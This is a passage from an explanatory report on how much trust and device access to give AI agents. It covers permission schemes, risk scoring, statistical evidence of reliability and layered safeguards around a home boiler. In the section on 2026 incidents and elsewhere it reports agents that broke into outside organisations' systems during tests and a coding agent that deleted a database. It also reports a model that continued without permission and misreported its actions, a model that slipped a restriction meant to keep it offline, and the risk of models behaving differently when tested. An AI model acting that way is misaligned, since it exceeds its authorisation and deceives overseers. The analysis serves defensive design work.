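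An agent may also be competent and free of outside influence and still do something its operator would have forbidden. Good intent here means that an agent's actions serve its operator's aims when nobody is interfering, whether or not the agent has an inner life. No attacker was behind the coding agent that deleted the database in the PocketOS case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, at least three of them during misconfigured tests. None of these cases involved physical equipment, but in all of them capable agents went beyond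 the work they had been given.

In the Genentech foam case, by contrast, Claude was trying to finish the test but did not understand bubbles. Nothing suggests that it was pursuing another aim or that anyone had interfered with it. An expert's explanation solved the problem at once, and better protection against hijacking would not have helped.

Each quality therefore needs its own test. Carnegie Mellon's researchers could rotate a plate to see whether the system stopped. To test resistance, they could print an instruction on the plate's label and see whether the agent obeyed it. Intent is the hardest of the three to test, because an agent that can tell it is being tested may behave differently at other times.

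## How do trust levels work, and where does device access fall in them?

A trust level combines several findings about an agent into one grade. An operator has to know which agent is acting, how competent it is, what it intends and how well it resists manipulation. People use the word "trust" for all of these.

### Four meanings of trust

Suppose an agent has managed a household's boiler for a year. It signs in to the boiler's software with a valid key, which establishes trust in its identity by distinguishing it from a neighbour's agent. It has also kept the water at the right temperature every day, which gives the householder a record of its reliability.

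A householder can know that an agent is genuine and competent without knowing whether a stranger could redirect it. Gemini was both when a stranger's calendar invitation made it turn on a boiler. If nobody sent the householder's agent a malicious invitation during the year, its record contains no evidence of how well it resists manipulation.

Confidence in the agent's aims is a separate matter. Keeping the shower water warm for a year is weak evidence that the agent has good aims, because an agent with other aims would also have had little reason to let the water go cold.

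A single score can hide a weakness in one of these qualities. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a scoring system for software agents that weights accuracy at 25%, safety, consistency and compliance at 20% each, and efficiency at 15%. An agent that scores 55 out of 100 on safety and 100 on everything else gets a total of 91, which is within the top tier's range. AWS therefore also sets a minimum for the safety score alone. The safety score covers whether the agent respects boundaries and detects hostile content, so it gives some evidence about manipulation, but none of the five scores directly measures the agent's aims.

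### Trust and autonomy

Trust in an agent depends on the evidence about it, while autonomy is how far the agent acts without involving its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant who gives advice, an approver who signs off consequential actions, or an observer who can only watch and press an off-switch.

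A developer can choose any of these roles for the same agent. For example, a manufacturer might place a lot of trust in a thoroughly tested agent but still require an engineer to approve every firmware installation, which would leave the agent little autonomy.

*Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, from the chip company NVIDIA, holds that most of the risk lies in the tools an agent can use, so more autonomy does not in itself mean more risk. Its examples of sensitive actions include moving a robot and setting a thermostat. However, more autonomy makes an agent harder to predict. In a simple system, a developer can list every route by which outside text might reach a sensitive tool. At NVIDIA's highest level of autonomy, the model chooses its tools freely and can revise its own plan, so the number of routes typically grows exponentially with the number of times it does so.

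NVIDIA suggests taint tracing as one remedy. Software marks a task once it takes in untrusted material, then blocks sensitive tools or asks for fresh approval. An assistant that had just read a stranger's calendar invitation would need the user's consent to open a window, however good its general record. But in a highly autonomous system the mark can spread to every later step, and NVIDIA concedes that tracing becomes almost intractable. A household agent that reads email every morning might carry the mark all day. NVIDIA's last resort is for a person to approve every use of a sensitive tool.

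### What agents gain and lose under published schemes

In the AWS scheme, every new agent starts on probation, whatever its test results. To move up a tier, it must keep its score at least five points above the bottom of that tier throughout a window of 50 actions. The software demotes it immediately if its safety score drops below the minimum or if it detects a prompt injection. If people reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its safety score cannot exceed 70.

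In Scarab, whoever sets up an agent assigns its trust level, rather than having the agent earn it. The level is written in a manifest, a configuration file that also lists the agent's individual permissions. The software rejects the manifest if any permission is above the agent's level. Even a "privileged" agent cannot write to the directories that hold the underlying system's programs. A boiler manufacturer that copied this rule would prevent agents at every level from modifying firmware.

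The autonomy levels are a design choice too, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body test the agent and certify the highest level at which it may run. A new tool or working environment would invalidate the certificate.

The scheme closest to physical devices appeared in July 2026. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) grades systems that act through physical hardware, from T0 to T5:

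- **T0:** Nobody has substantiated any claim of trustworthiness. An impressive demonstration may still be at this level.
- **T1:** The system performs narrow, mostly predefined behaviour under constant supervision, with independent limits on such things as speed and force.
- **T2:** It performs selected skills under monitoring and can stop after a recognised fault, but it still relies on timely human help.
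- **T3:** It handles a complete task under validated conditions, such as a warehouse robot picking known types of object.
- **T4:** It handles several tasks and a defined set of foreseeable failures without needing anyone to respond at once.
- **T5:** A managed process keeps checking whether the evidence still justifies the system's authority as its tasks, software and surroundings change.

A level applies to a particular robot doing a particular task in a particular setting, so the same machine can be at T3 with one tool and T1 with another. The level cannot exceed what the weakest safety-critical part of the evidence supports. A narrow industrial system could therefore reach T4 while a robot with a far more general model stayed at T1. The proposal leaves numerical thresholds to each industry's standards, so until those exist, two companies could grade the same robot differently.

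| Scheme | What earns a higher level | What lowers it | What the highest level permits | Does it name devices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | A sustained score over 50 actions | A low score, a safety failure or a detected injection | Full access, with an audit afterwards | No |
| Scarab | Nothing, because the manifest assigns it | No automatic demotion described | Everything except the underlying system's directories | No |
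| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The developer's choice, which an outside body would certify | New tools or a new environment would void the certificate | Action without any user involvement | No, only "consequential actions" |
| *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* | Stronger evidence in all five areas it assesses | Expired evidence, lost monitoring, unresolved incidents or changed equipment | Continued authority through managed changes, within a stated boundary | Yes: sensors, actuators and firmware updates |

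The two software schemes fit devices badly without changes. AWS lets agents on probation read and list, but not write. Listening to a bedroom microphone counts as reading, so a rule that separates only reading from writing would allow it for an agent with no track record. At the top tier, AWS replaces approval with an audit afterward. For firmware, that audit might come only after a bad update has left a boiler unable to start. AWS also records the state before each action so that operators can recover from mistakes, which would help with a wrong set point but not with a boiler disabled by bad firmware. AWS designed the scheme for work such as refunds and support tickets, where these choices make more sense.

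*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists firmware updates and sensor recalibration among the changes that can invalidate existing evidence. It does not list installing firmware as something an agent at a given level may do. So an agent that installs new firmware on its own robot may undermine the evidence for its own level. This is a reason to restrict the third and sixth steps on the boiler's ladder even when the change is harmless, because afterwards nobody has tested the system that is running.

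### Phones as a precedent

Phone operating systems have long sorted software by its access to hardware. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* describes several types of permission. An app gets "normal" permissions automatically on installation, because they carry very little risk. It must ask the user for "runtime" permissions, which include the camera and microphone, while it is running. It gets a "signature" permission only if it is signed with the same cryptographic certificate as the operating system or the app that defined the permission.

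These categories have changed over time. Up to Android 5.1, users agreed to an app's riskier permissions when they installed or updated it. Version 6.0 moved the request to when the app is in use, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Runtime permissions*. The project also says that Android 10 added a runtime permission for activity recognition, so an app must now ask before it can detect activities such as walking or cycling.

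Android restricts system updates much more tightly. An app needs both the REBOOT and RECOVERY permissions to install a system update through Android's standard function, according to Android Developers. An older copy of Android's source code from the e Foundation reserves RECOVERY for software that carries the system's signature or is part of the system. Android also has a function that verifies the update's signature, so an app with permission to start an update still can't install just any file.

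The user of an ordinary Android phone can give a downloaded app access to the microphone with one tap, but cannot give it access to the system updater. This difference is sensible because most people can decide who may listen to them, but few can judge whether new system software is sound, and a bad update could disable the phone.

An agent is harder to place in these categories than an app. Android's signature permissions rest on identity, and they work best when signed software does roughly what its maker wrote it to do, but an agent works out its actions as it goes. *SoK* (Shi, Du et al., 2025) gives the example of the Doubao AI Phone, whose built-in agent could simulate taps on the screen. In the paper's reconstruction, users asked the agent to grab tickets in flash sales, it tapped every 50 milliseconds, and fraud detection on services such as WeChat and Alipay flagged the users as bots.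 Many accounts were reportedly frozen in December 2025. The agent was genuine, the users had consented, and nobody meant any harm, but the permission to tap didn't limit how fast the agent could do it.

Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that no checker can examine every possible agent in advance and decide correctly whether it will ever break the rules. Somebody could build an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and deletes the system's files only if that program stops. A checker that correctly classified every such agent as safe or unsafe would also reveal whether each simulated program stops. Deciding this for every program is known as the halting problem, and no general method can solve it, so the checker cannot exist.

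The proof rules out a checker that works for all agents, but somebody might still establish useful facts about one particular agent. The proof also concerns only what an agent will try to do, so a lock that blocks the deletion works even if nobody predicted the attempt.

### Scoring the action

Shi and colleagues propose to compare the trust available at a given moment with the risk of the action the agent wants to take. They score an action from three sides: the confidentiality of the data it touches, how hard it is to reverse, and how widely its effects could spread. The risk is the highest of the three scores:

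risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

Trust is the product of five factors, each between 0 and 1. The factors are the source of the information, the model's certainty, whether it reaches the same view when it reasons again, the origin of the tool, and the safety of the tool's output. If all five are 0.9, trust is 0.59. The same agent can have high trust when it acts on its user's direct request and very low trust when it acts on text from a web page, whose source score in the paper is 0.1. The formula therefore captures some of the risk that the agent is being manipulated, but little about the agent's aims.

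The decision depends on the ratio of the two:

safety margin = trust / risk

If the margin reaches an upper threshold, the agent may proceed. If it falls between the upper and lower thresholds, a person must decide. If the margin is below the lower threshold, the system refuses. The table applies these rules to the boiler and two other devices, with an upper threshold of 1.2, a lower threshold of 1.0 and trust of 0.8. All its scores are illustrative.

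| Action | Confidentiality | Irreversibility | Scope | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read last week's burner log | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Allow |
| Read the live water temperature | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Allow |
| Change the sensor's calibration | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Ask |
| Command the burner within its limits | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Allow |
| Raise the safety limit | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Ask |
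| Replace the firmware in one boiler | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Refuse |
| Send new firmware to 10,000 boilers | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Refuse |
| Switch on a lamp | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Allow |
| Listen to a live bedroom microphone | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Ask |

Firmware ranks highest because it scores 0.9 for irreversibility and, when one update goes to every home, 1.0 for scope. The microphone outranks both the lamp and the burner, although it moves nothing. Each device is rated by its highest score. An average would give the microphone only 0.3, because its low scores for other risks would offset its high score for intrusion.

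Calibration gets the same score as raising the limit because a false offset can make the limit ineffective. The burner command scores 0.5 because water near 85 °C can scald someone. If the maximum temperature were lower, the same command would warrant a lower score and require less trust.

Trust can never exceed 1, so with an upper threshold of 1.2, no action with a risk above about 0.83 can proceed without a person's approval. Even an agent with perfect trust would have to ask before replacing firmware. This suits an operator who thinks somebody should always check new firmware, but one who wants urgent security fixes to install overnight would need a different threshold.

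The formula also has weaknesses. It leaves out how likely the harm is, so it ranks actions by how bad they could be rather than by expected loss. It uses only the highest score, so it doesn't show how harms add up. In the table, going from one boiler to 10,000 raises the risk only from 0.9 to 1.0. It also scores each action separately, so an agent could adjust the set point every minute until the gas valve wears out without making a request that scores above 0.5.

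There is little evidence that the method works. For the ticket example, Shi and colleagues calculate a margin of 0.2, which would have blocked the rapid tapping. But they chose the scores after the event, whereas a real system would have had to assign them before anyone knew the outcome. They also counted tapping speed under the safety of a tool's output, where it does not obviously belong. The example therefore only illustrates the calculation. Shi and colleagues present their framework as a way to organise existing work, not as a rigid guide, and the numbers seem best treated the same way. The three questions are useful even to an operator who doesn't calculate a margin.

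### Is one level for all devices too coarse?

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels of autonomy. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asks whether a system should have one level or several, depending on the action and the context. For example, an agent might control heating well but robot arms badly. If one trust level covers both, the operator must either deny it access to the heating or give it access to the arms. Reavis also asks whether any AI should have the second-highest level of autonomy over physical systems, and leaves the answer to each organisation.

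The objection is correct, and it is strongest against schemes that promote agents by score. An agent could collect 50 good results closing support tickets and gain access to a heating system it has no experience with. The number of results needed to justify a promotion is a statistical question, but no number of results from the wrong task is enough.

The natural reply is to grant permission separately for each device and action. The agent may then command the boiler within its limits and read the robot arm's position, but do nothing else. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* already ties its levels to specific tasks and equipment, and Android has separate permissions for the camera and the microphone.

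A house with 20 devices and six steps of access for each has 120 possible permissions for every agent, and a householder asked about all of them will probably approve most unread. Android reduces the number of dialogs by grouping related permissions, such as those for sending and receiving text messages, but this gives the user somewhat less precise control. Risk scores could help more, because a manufacturer could set defaults for the low-scoring actions and leave the householder a short list that includes the microphone and the safety limit.

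### Does a top level create a single point of failure?

If one agent reaches the highest level and receives access to the boiler's firmware, the cameras and the front-door lock, anyone who hijacks it controls all three. A better record earns the agent more permissions, which make it a more attractive target. Splitting the permissions among ten agents would be less convenient, but an attacker would have to hijack several of them to do the same damage.

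A high trust level can avoid much of this if it makes an agent eligible for a permission without granting it. Scarab is designed to work this way. An agent's level limits which permissions it can have, and its manifest must still list each one. But Scarab's own example of a privileged agent uses a wildcard to request every permission. In the AWS scheme, the top tier means full access.

Android has a stricter version of the same idea. A phone's maker can preinstall apps in a "privileged" location, which makes them eligible for powerful permissions. Android Open Source Project's *Privileged permission allowlist* explains that since Android 9 the maker must also explicitly grant or deny each privileged permission that such an app requests. If the maker overlooks one, the phone does not start. Android Open Source Project's *9.1. Permissions* requires both that the app be in the privileged location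 and that the permission be on that app's list.

In the house, the highest trust level would make the agent eligible for firmware work. When the boiler needs an update, the operator would grant permission for that boiler and that update only, and the permission would expire afterwards. An attacker who hijacked the agent at any other time would have no access to firmware. During the update, the attacker could still harm that boiler, but no other devices.

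An agent that can edit the list of permissions can grant itself access, so the list has to be stored where the agent cannot change it. Agents can also borrow permissions from one another by delegating work. Under the AWS rule for delegated work, an action gets the lowest trust tier of any agent in the chain, so an agent on probation cannot get firmware installed by asking a top-tier agent to do it.

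Permissions granted separately can combine to allow something nobody intended. If an operator lets an agent view a camera on Monday to check for a parcel, and lets it send email on Thursday, the agent can then email pictures of the house to others unless the camera permission has lapsed.

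## How much evidence would justify the highest trust level?

If an agent runs a home boiler for a year without a dangerous mistake, that record statistically shows only that it makes such mistakes less often than about three times a year. That is far too weak a claim to justify letting the agent replace firmware. Engineers who design protective systems have spent decades developing methods to work out how much evidence a stronger claim needs.

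### Targets for protective functions

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that sets how rarely a protective system may fail dangerously and how its makers show this. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, starts from the harm. Engineers estimate how often a hazard would hurt somebody without the protective system, decide how often they can tolerate that, and require the system to make up the difference. Suppose the boiler's firmware lets the water overheat once in 10 years, and the household can accept dangerous overheating once in 5,000 years. The mechanical cut-out may then fail on at most one in 500 of the occasions when it has to act. (Both periods are invented.)

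The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. A target of one in 500 falls within SIL 2. For functions that work often or continuously, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead. According to the industrial equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs, SIL 1 allows at most one such failure in 100,000 hours and SIL 2 at most one in 1,000,000. Each further level is ten times stricter.

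A safety integrity level (SIL) belongs to a protective function such as the cut-out, so nobody can properly call an agent "SIL 2". It also counts only dangerous failures, such as scalding someone, and leaves out others, such as an agent leaving the water lukewarm.

The hourly limits are still a reasonable standard for agents with deep access. If an agent can rewrite the program that contains the 85 °C limit, that limit is only as dependable as the agent, so it would be odd to accept less evidence about the agent than about the limit.

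### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has a probability p of failing dangerously in any hour, and the hours are independent. The chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

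If a system completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, as in the tables for safety integrity levels (SILs) in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

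A year has 8,760 hours, so a year without failures gives an upper limit of 3/8,760 failures per hour, or three a year. Showing that the rate is below one failure in a million hours takes about 3 million failure-free hours, which is 342 years on one device or 125 days on 1,000 devices. The table applies the rule to the upper limit of each level.

| Level | Dangerous failures allowed | Clean hours needed (95%) | On one device | On 1,000 devices |
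|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

The same arithmetic works for actions. The 50 actions over which AWS's scheme judges a promotion could show, if all of them went well, an error rate below about 6%. Carnegie Mellon's system blocked all six of the faults that researchers created, but six successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. (With so few trials the short formula is too rough, so this figure comes from the full equation.)

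If the agent has one dangerous failure during testing, the one-in-a-million claim requires about 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million. Even an agent three times safer than the target has only a 37% chance of completing 3 million hours without one, so its developer needs either a much better agent or a longer test.

### Flight software and self-driving cars

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) examines this problem for systems such as aircraft controls, using a requirement that software have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Software that only just met it would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

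Engineers could try to shorten testing by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the reliability target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Cars pose a similar problem because deaths are rare compared with the distance people drive. In the United States there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no worse than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the same death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

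Common harms are much easier to measure. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough for a comparison. A boiler company could likewise learn fairly quickly how often an agent leaves houses cold, but it would take much longer to learn how often the agent scalds somebody. Littlewood concludes more generally, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

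### Why agents strain the method

The calculations above are optimistic because they assume that the future will resemble the test. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a customer with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, more than SIL 3 requires. They still reject the claim that the system meets SIL 3, because the new application would have to supply the same inputs in the same proportions as the old one.

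They give the example of software that stops its normal work and enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination never appears in the old logs, but if it occurs now and then in the new installation, the software will fail there despite its excellent record. An agent meets unfamiliar inputs all the time, because it moves to other houses and people phrase their requests differently.

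Attackers make this worse. Someone who knows which input triggers maintenance mode can send it repeatedly, and an attacker can write a malicious sentence that would never appear by chance in a billion hours. A long record without attacks therefore provides no estimate of the failure rate during an attack.

The record also covers one version of the agent, with its particular instructions and tools. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends analyzing every change that could affect safety, then running targeted tests for small changes and a renewed evaluation for large ones. That is sensible, but engineers must still judge how much of the old record counts. A 125-day test is also long for this industry. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training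 company's latest AI model*. An operator may therefore want to replace the agent before its test is over.

A less obvious difficulty is that the rule of three assumes each run starts afresh, unaffected by earlier runs. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that even the Linux kernel does not quite start afresh, because it leaves part of the computer's memory uncleared to help generate random numbers. An agent that keeps notes about a household from one month to the next departs much further from this assumption.

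Testing on 1,000 devices is not always equivalent to running 1,000 separate tests, because copies of one model share its faults and may all meet the same conditions.

Adding a second program to check the first helps less than one might hope. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than unrelated faults would explain. Testing rarely uncovers such related failures. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. If their failures were unrelated, they would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. A 100-year test would probably contain no joint failure, so the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently. Two language models trained on much the same text could also share faults.

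An agent may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when the car was undergoing an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during the test. Engineers wrote that behaviour on purpose, but a model could acquire something similar in training without anyone intending it. Running the same recognisable test for more hours would not reveal the difference.

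Finally, the method requires testers to detect every failure. A record based on the agent's own reports can miss failures, since Li's agents usually reported success even after duplicating a request. A separate thermometer gives better evidence about the boiler than the agent's account of what it did.

### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not always report its actions honestly. In internal tests, it sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", Rai (2026) reports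 in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

The model had also improved by becoming less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The same conflict would arise with an agent controlling a boiler. Its persistence would be useful until the water reached the 85 °C limit, but if the water still wasn't hot enough, the agent could look for a way to raise the limit.

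Other models exceeded their scope in real systems. After the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in July, Meta and Google disclosed similar ones in August and September, also during cybersecurity tests. Google's Gemini got into three companies by guessing passwords or finding them in a public repository. Meta blamed a configuration mistake that gave its model internet access during the test. According to KTVU, Google published its cases only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, so a company's silence is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

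Anthropic found three of its cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, or about one organisation for every 47,000 runs. If the break-ins were spread evenly, a test of 1,000 runs would have had a 98% chance of finding none. The real rate is harder to interpret because most of the runs may have given the model no opportunity to break in. If so, the rate among the runs that did was much higher.

These incidents were digital, so they give no failure rate for a physical device. Many of the models were supposed to be attacking something, so they were more likely to look for a way into a system than an agent that heats water would be. A model's postponement is also not always evidence of misbehaviour. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but its chief executive said no incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

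The incidents do count against assuming that a capable agent will stay within its instructions just because it understands them. They also show that operators can be wrong about what an agent can reach, and an agent connected to a boiler could exploit the same kind of configuration mistake. But OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in tests before its release, so testing can catch behaviour that is common enough.

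Detection may still come too late when an agent controls a physical device, because a robot arm can injure somebody in less than a second. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around a restriction meant to keep it offline during training and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reports.

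### Promotion in stages

No practical test can establish in advance whether an agent deserves the highest trust level, which is the main argument for promoting agents gradually. An operator can start an agent on tasks where mistakes do no harm and give it more authority as the evidence grows.

Simulation comes first because it is inexpensive and can run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli note that this works best for systems that act rarely. Suppose an agent spends three seconds each day choosing a boiler's set point. In simulation, 100 copies could make 3 million of these decisions in about a day, equivalent to more than 8,000 years of use. If they made no errors, that would show an error rate below one in a million decisions, but only for the situations in the simulation. Simulation would have missed the sputtering machine's swapped gas valves, because the emulator contained the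 same mistake.

Tests on real equipment, away from the public, also expose the agent to friction, delays and foaming samples. These tests are slower, so testers should choose difficult cases, such as a disconnected sensor or a printed instruction in the camera's view. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends grouping automatically generated cases by the cause of failure, so that testers do not mistake many versions of one problem for broad coverage.

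The paper also recommends scoring success and safety together, because an agent can complete its task unsafely or fail safely. Suppose an agent delivers hot water in 95 of 100 trials, but raises the safety limit to do so in 10 of those 95. Its completion rate is 95%, but its safe-success rate is 85%. A promotion scheme that counted only completed tasks would reward the agent for the 10 unsafe trials.

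In supervised use, the agent does real work but a person can stop it, so the resulting record reflects the performance of both. If an engineer rejects a command that would have overheated the water, nobody is harmed, but the testers should still count the command as a dangerous failure by the agent. Kalra and Paddock explain that developers of self-driving cars can similarly analyse each moment when a safety driver took over and work out whether the car would have crashed. Such near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner.

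Limited deployment is the first stage that shows how the agent copes with ordinary households, and it exposes them to any problems the earlier stages missed. A month on 100 boilers gives 72,000 hours of operation. Even if no dangerous failures occur in that time, the true rate could plausibly be one in 24,000 hours. At that rate, 1,000 boilers would have about 30 dangerous failures in the second month. Even after a perfect trial, the operator should therefore expand tenfold only if the worst plausible result is tolerable.

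| Stage | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the agent handles very many foreseeable situations | Anything the simulation gets wrong or leaves out |
| Controlled physical tests | Timing, contact with real materials, response to deliberate faults | Ordinary users and rare events |
| Supervised use | How often the agent proposes something dangerous in real work | How it would act if nobody could intervene |
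| Limited deployment | An upper limit on failures under everyday conditions | Rarer failures, other settings and determined attackers |

### Which rates could somebody show today?

A laboratory needs only 3,000 error-free trials, and a dependable way to check each result, to show that an agent gives fewer than one wrong command in 1,000. QuEra's search tried about 12,500 laser settings, and none made the laser jump to a wrong frequency. If those trials had been independent, they would have put the rate of such jumps below about one in 4,000. That figure applies to one laser on one bench, and to a failure that would have injured nobody.

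A manufacturer with 1,000 connected boilers could show that its agent meets the SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours after about two weeks without a failure. The SIL 2 limit would take four months, and the company would have to keep the same model, instructions and tools throughout. Both tests are feasible for routine commands under stable conditions. The SIL 3 limit would take 3.4 years, and by then the company would probably have changed the model. With 10,000 boilers it would take four months, but the company would first need a reason to trust the agent with that many. Testing alone can't show that an agent meets the SIL 4 limit.

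Firmware is a harder case because an agent installs it rarely. Showing that fewer than one update in 1,000 is dangerous takes 3,000 consecutive safe updates, or 250 years at one update a month. The company could run 3,000 updates on test units in much less time, but each real update changes something different, and trials of similar changes provide little evidence about an unusual one.

No amount of testing would establish an agent's general failure rate under attack, because the attacker decides what the agent encounters. Testers can report how many known attacks the agent resisted, but the next attacker may use one they didn't test.

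Engineers can supplement test records with knowledge of how a system works inside. Ladkin and Littlewood consider this knowledge necessary in most cases but rarely sufficient. It helps with QuEra's finished controller, which people can read line by line, and much less with a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can check that way. An operator could not demonstrate today that an agent controlling a fleet's firmware achieves SIL 3 performance. An independent protective system, such as the cut-out on the boiler's pipe, reduces how much the operator has to prove about the agent. Engineers can test the cut-out's metal disc thousands of times, and it behaves the same whichever model is running.

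## How can device access be limited without relying on the agent's judgement?

Nothing an agent sends can reach the cut-out on the boiler's pipe. An operator can build other limits that are nearly as isolated from the agent, using software that sits between the agent and the burner and that the agent cannot change. Each limit catches some errors and misses others, so the boiler needs several.

### Six layers around a boiler

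The householder could install a gateway, a small computer between the agent and the boiler, and set the boiler to accept commands only from it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a similar division for software agents, in which the model proposes an action and the host program decides whether to carry it out. The paper does not claim a formal guarantee of safety, but this division lets the host program refuse a bad proposal from the model.

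The gateway first checks the agent's identity, usually with a cryptographic key, and then checks whether the agent has permission for the requested action. In Sharma and Grossman (2026), *AC4A*, a permission pairs a resource with an action, such as "set point, write". Software outside the agent intercepts every call and blocks it unless a current permission covers it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to find room for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting other events. An agent without permission to delete events couldn't do this. The operator can also set each permission to expire.

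Sharma and Grossman say that access control can ensure that an action is permitted, but not that it is correct. It also relies on the application to state which permission each call requires. If the boiler's driver wrongly lists the calibration offset as an ordinary setting, the gateway will let any agent with permission to change ordinary settings change the offset.

The next step is to check the value itself against the safety limits. These could be the limits declared in a Model Hardware Standard reference file, provided that some program enforces them.

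The firmware can also cap how often the burner lights. The valve in the earlier example lasts for 100,000 openings, so a cap of 40 starts a day would keep it working for almost seven years even if the agent used all 40 every day. However, a family that has used up its 40 starts gets no more hot water until midnight.

A watchdog is a timer that the agent's computer must keep resetting with a regular message, called a heartbeat. If the agent raises the set point to 75 °C for half an hour to disinfect the pipes and its computer then crashes, the watchdog returns the set point to 60 °C after two minutes without a heartbeat. It doesn't switch the burner off completely, because in January that could freeze the pipes. The timer has to run in or near the boiler so that it still works when the network fails. Morabito and Tatipamula argue more generally that fast reactions should be handled close to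 the device and strategy by remote computers.

| Layer | An error it stops | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A neighbour's agent sends commands to the wrong boiler | Somebody hijacks the householder's own agent |
| Expiring permission for named actions | The agent recalibrates the sensor to save gas | The agent sets the water too cold, which it has permission to do |
| Check against safety limits | The agent sends 600 instead of 60 | The sensor reads 15 °C low, so "60" produces water at 75 °C |
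| Limits on rate and total use | The agent makes the burner light every minute | One harmful command |
| Watchdog | The agent's computer crashes while the water is unusually hot | The agent sends heartbeats and wrong commands together |
| Mechanical cut-out | Faulty firmware keeps the gas valve open | Water at 90 °C scalds somebody |

These layers are not fully independent, because one false temperature reading defeats both the control loop and the firmware's 85 °C limit.

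### A simple controller in reserve

Checking one command at a time is not enough for a device that keeps moving or heating after the command ends. The Simplex architecture handles this by pairing two controllers. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts of a run time assurance system. A complex controller, which could be an AI agent, normally runs the device. A safety controller does something simple enough for engineers to verify, such as closing a valve. A monitor watches the device, and decision logic hands control to the safety controller when the device nears the edge of its safe region.

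That edge lies some way inside the limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but nobody can stop it in time. If a robot arm can brake at a rate a and is a distance d from an obstacle, its highest safe speed is:

v = √(2 × a × d)

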